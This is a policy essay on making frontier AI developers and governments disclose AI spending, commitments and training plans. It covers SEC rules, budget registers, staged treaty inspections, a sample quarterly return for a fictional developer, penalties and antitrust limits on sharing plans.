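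The evidence comes from 7,856 filings that mentioned AI between November 2022 and September 2025. Of those with enough text to classify, 67% were positive and 18% negative. A language model classified them, so the percentages are approximate, and AI companies may have had a lot of good news in those years. The counts by company are stronger evidence, with only 14 filings from Amazon, 12 from Meta, 11 from Nvidia and 10 from Microsoft.

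Large companies report so few events partly because the legal standard for disclosure is whether information is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That depends on the size of the company. A $500 million contract might be essential to a start-up and trivial to Google. This standard therefore reveals least about AI at the companies that spend the most on it. The annual section would help, but it would cover strategy, risks and governance, without the line for AI development spending that investors would need to learn what Google DeepMind costs.

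Strauss and colleagues would also make it harder for companies to stay private. The SEC would count the people behind a pooled investment vehicle instead of counting the vehicle as one shareholder, and it would count more employees who hold shares. A company would have to register once it had raised perhaps $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders. The $1 billion threshold would cover every leading developer, some of which raise several times that in one round. The 250-shareholder threshold would also cover small start-ups with many small backers, so it would be better to apply it only to companies above a minimum size.

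Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, which they think has made reporting faster and reports easier to compare. That rule came 12 years after the SEC's first guidance on the subject, and an AI rule that took as long from 2026 would arrive in 2038. President Trump has also proposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. At its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue could more than double between two half-yearly reports.

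### Voluntary guidance and wider shareholding

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, prefers to build on existing reports. Its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* introduces draft recommendations for applying established sustainability and business-risk standards to AI. According to the Partnership, 96% of the world's 250 largest companies already report on sustainability, so they could adopt the recommendations without a new reporting system.

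This would cost little and would reach the many ordinary businesses that use AI. It would change much less for frontier developers. The announcement focuses on risks, strategy and oversight, and doesn't mention funders, commitments or training dates. The standard and the country would determine how late the information came and who checked it.

Bostrom (2025), a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. In the fullest American version of this proposal, the company is publicly listed, investors from any one foreign country may hold up to perhaps 20% of it, and legal barriers make it difficult for the US government to seize it.

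This plan would lead to some disclosure, though that isn't its aim, because a listed company has to publish accounts. It could also make disclosure less dangerous. A government that owned part of the leading developer would share in its profits, and in the race models, a rival's success encourages less recklessness when losing would do less harm. Bostrom expects the plan to have only a marginal effect on rivals' own programmes, which seems right for governments that want AI for defence.

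Foreign owners would learn less than they might hope, because small shareholders see the same accounts as everyone else and US security reviews can restrict the information that foreign investors receive. Bostrom notes that Alphabet and Meta are already publicly listed, although a few people control them. Despite Alphabet being listed, its shareholders still don't know how much DeepMind spends.

### A common form for governments

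A definition of public AI budgets should come before a deadline for disclosing them. Research spending is a good precedent. The OECD published the first edition of its Frascati Manual in 1963, and statisticians in many countries have since used its definitions to separate research from ordinary engineering and routine testing.

Governments could report two totals for AI spending, one for projects whose main purpose is AI and one for every project with an AI component, because any single definition would leave out too much or include too much. The Pentagon's two conflicting totals for fiscal 2021 would then have appeared side by side, and readers would have been less likely to mistake the difference for growth. Governments should also report computing infrastructure on its own line and exclude private pledges.

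A register could collect these figures every year. The United Nations has run one for military spending since the early 1980s, with a standard form and a simpler version for governments that can't complete it. Participation is voluntary and peaked at about 80 states in 2002, just over 40% of members, but by 2018 it had fallen to around 40 states, or about 20%. More than 120 states have reported at least once.

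The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which compiles its own figures, has found that many governments that don't submit the UN form publish their military budgets at home. The decline in submissions therefore seems to be due more to neglect than to secrecy. But nobody audits the submissions, and the institute's estimates of China's military spending are well above the official figure, partly because that figure omits some items.

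An AI register would probably have the same weaknesses. Its usefulness would also depend heavily on the United States and China. A register covering only those two countries would be useful, but one covering 40 others would reveal little about the race. Outsiders could compare reported infrastructure spending with satellite estimates of data-centre power, but research grants and salaries would be much harder to check.

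A register published nine months after the end of the budget year would give a rival little operational help. It would also come too late to warn of a sudden sprint, because a government could start one and make a great deal of progress before the next return was due.

### Inspection in stages

A treaty to slow AI development would need faster and more intrusive checks than a budget register. Some proposals for an agreement between the United States and China offer several levels of access, depending on what the agreement permits.

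If the two governments banned large training runs, each could declare its data centres and let the other's inspectors visit them. The inspectors would check that the chips were idle or only serving customers, and they wouldn't need to see how anyone trains a model. If training continued, auditors from both countries could work inside the sites and release reports after both governments had removed sensitive details. The most open arrangement would be to publish nearly all the research, including code and experiment records, and withhold only the models and some of the data.

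Limiting how fast data can leave the building would help protect the models. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model. The limit would do much less to protect ideas, because a researcher can memorise a new training method and walk out with it.

More openness helps secret projects elsewhere, which can copy the methods. It also lets outside scientists check whether regulators understand the risks, and it makes a head start in methods less valuable, since everyone would soon have them. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to secret projects depends on how easily such a project could get enough chips. For an agreement that only limits compute, the first level of disclosure would probably be enough, and it is by far the easiest to negotiate.

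### A sample return

A one-page quarterly return for developers could combine the best parts of these proposals. This example is for Larkspur AI, a fictional private developer, and covers the quarter ending September 30, 2027. "Delayed" means the authority sees the figure at once and the public sees it later.

| Line | Entry | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders that supplied over 5% of money and compute in the past three years | Northgate Cloud 35%, Halden Capital 25%, Qasr Fund 15%, Brightline Chips 10% | Public | Names help outsiders spot conflicts of interest and reveal little about research |
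| Prices and terms in each contract | Attached | Confidential | Suppliers and rival funders could use them in negotiations |
| Cash and liquid investments | $6 billion | Delayed 60 days | Accountants need time, and listed rivals publish theirs |
| Non-cancellable commitments | $30 billion, of which $4 billion is due within one year and $11 billion in the two years after that | Delayed 60 days | Lenders and the public need to know when the bills arrive |
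| Commitments that Larkspur can cancel within 90 days | $8 billion | Delayed 60 days | A separate line keeps them out of the binding total |
| Compute used | 65% research, 35% service | Delayed 12 months | A fresh figure would help rivals estimate costs and the pace of research |
| Next large training run | Starts March or April 2028, with 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ calculations, at Northgate's Ohio site | Confidential until release of the model | A rival might hurry its own run |

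Larkspur may have announced deals worth $38 billion, but only $30 billion is binding, and its cash covers the first year's bills. A return would not include unsigned deals, so Nvidia's letter of intent to OpenAI would have added nothing to one filed in September 2025.

The first line covers funding instead of shares because New York's ownership statement would omit Brightline Chips, which has lent money to Larkspur but owns none of it. The return also counts cloud credits, which made up more than half of Northgate's share of the funding.

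Publishing the cash balance could hurt a developer that is running out of money, because a rival might cut prices to drive it out of business. Publicly listed developers already face this risk. The authority could give financially weak companies more time to publish, but investors would soon take a delay as a sign of trouble. A single deadline for all developers avoids that problem.

The compute split needs careful wording because the same chips can train a model at night and serve customers during the day. Suppose a $2 billion cluster spends 60% of its time on research. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, $1.2 billion would probably count as AI development. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball includes spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. That test might count the full $2 billion, or nothing if research fell to 40% of the cluster's time. The return would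 be better based on chip hours than dollars, since Larkspur could record the hours as it used the chips.

On the training line, Larkspur would enter a schedule instead of a forecast. It would file the schedule six months ahead, as the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, and correct it if the start moved by more than a month. Once the model was on sale, the authority would publish the planned and actual start dates together. After a few years, the public would know how reliable each developer's schedules were without seeing the current ones.

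### Catching a false return

The easiest way to check reported spending is to have both parties to a contract report it. If Northgate also had to report its contracts, the authority could compare the two returns. Suppose Larkspur listed $30 billion of binding commitments while its suppliers reported $38 billion. Either Larkspur had correctly classified the other $8 billion as non-binding and a supplier had counted it as binding, or one of them had made a false report. The authority could find out which by reading the contracts. SpaceX's filing accidentally revealed part of Anthropic's compute bill in much the same way.

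Banks can confirm cash balances directly to an auditor. Cloud companies' usage records could support the compute split, but a developer that owned its data centres would need an outside auditor to sample its logs. For a planned training run, the authority could look at chip deliveries, power contracts, and perhaps satellite images of the site. This evidence could show that Larkspur wasn't able to start in March, but it wouldn't prove that the company meant to.

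Employees may be the first to notice when a developer lies, and Transformer argues that protecting whistleblowers makes exposure more likely. It also quotes Peter Wildeford's complaint that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors with a financial interest in the developer, but the annual audit would cover the developer's safety framework, not its spending.

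Penalties have to be large enough to deter developers from withholding or falsifying information. New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a missing or false ownership statement. Anthropic earned that yearly amount in about three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a lie were worth $50 million to a developer and the authority had a one in five chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to deter the lie. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day would reach that amount in just over eight months.

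Someone also has to read what developers file. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post critical of the bill, predicts that the new office will be unprepared and short of resources. A one-page form would suit a small office better than hundreds of pages of safety documents. The post also points out that the office could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't extend the rules to smaller developers if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

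Confidential disclosures can leak, as Anthropic's draft S-1 did. New York limits access to its confidential risk reports to authorised staff and exempts them from freedom of information requests, but the exemption wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The authority should therefore collect no more than it needs. If developers reported a two-month window and a broad range of compute, the authority would know when to pay attention, and the information would be less useful to a thief than an exact date and a technical plan.

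### When competitors share plans

Developers could exchange this information directly instead of through the authority, which would be faster but legally risky. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of prices or production plans between competitors as evidence of such an agreement. Two developers that shared the release dates of their next models could use them to avoid competing.

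On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit is only an allegation, but it concerns public statements, and a company's lawyers will be even more nervous about exchanging training dates privately.

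A legal duty to report removes much of this risk, because a developer that sends its figures to an authority as the law requires is not making an agreement with its competitors. The risk returns if the authority passes one developer's current plans to another, or if the developers meet to decide what to report.

Old American guidelines for the health industry suggest how to publish totals safely. They protected most exchanges of data on prices and costs if an independent body collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any statistic. These conditions still make sense, although regulators withdrew the guidelines in 2023 and following them no longer guarantees protection.

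The last two would be hard to meet in frontier AI, because there are only about five leading developers, and one or two of them may hold more than a quarter of the compute. If the authority published the total compute of three developers, each could subtract its own and learn the combined compute of the other two. A long delay would protect developers better than adding their figures together, which is another reason to hold back the compute split for a year.

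Discussions about pausing or slowing development are harder to fit into a return because their purpose is to coordinate. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may discuss and when a government official should be present. Customers could still sue, since only Congress can change the law that the courts apply.
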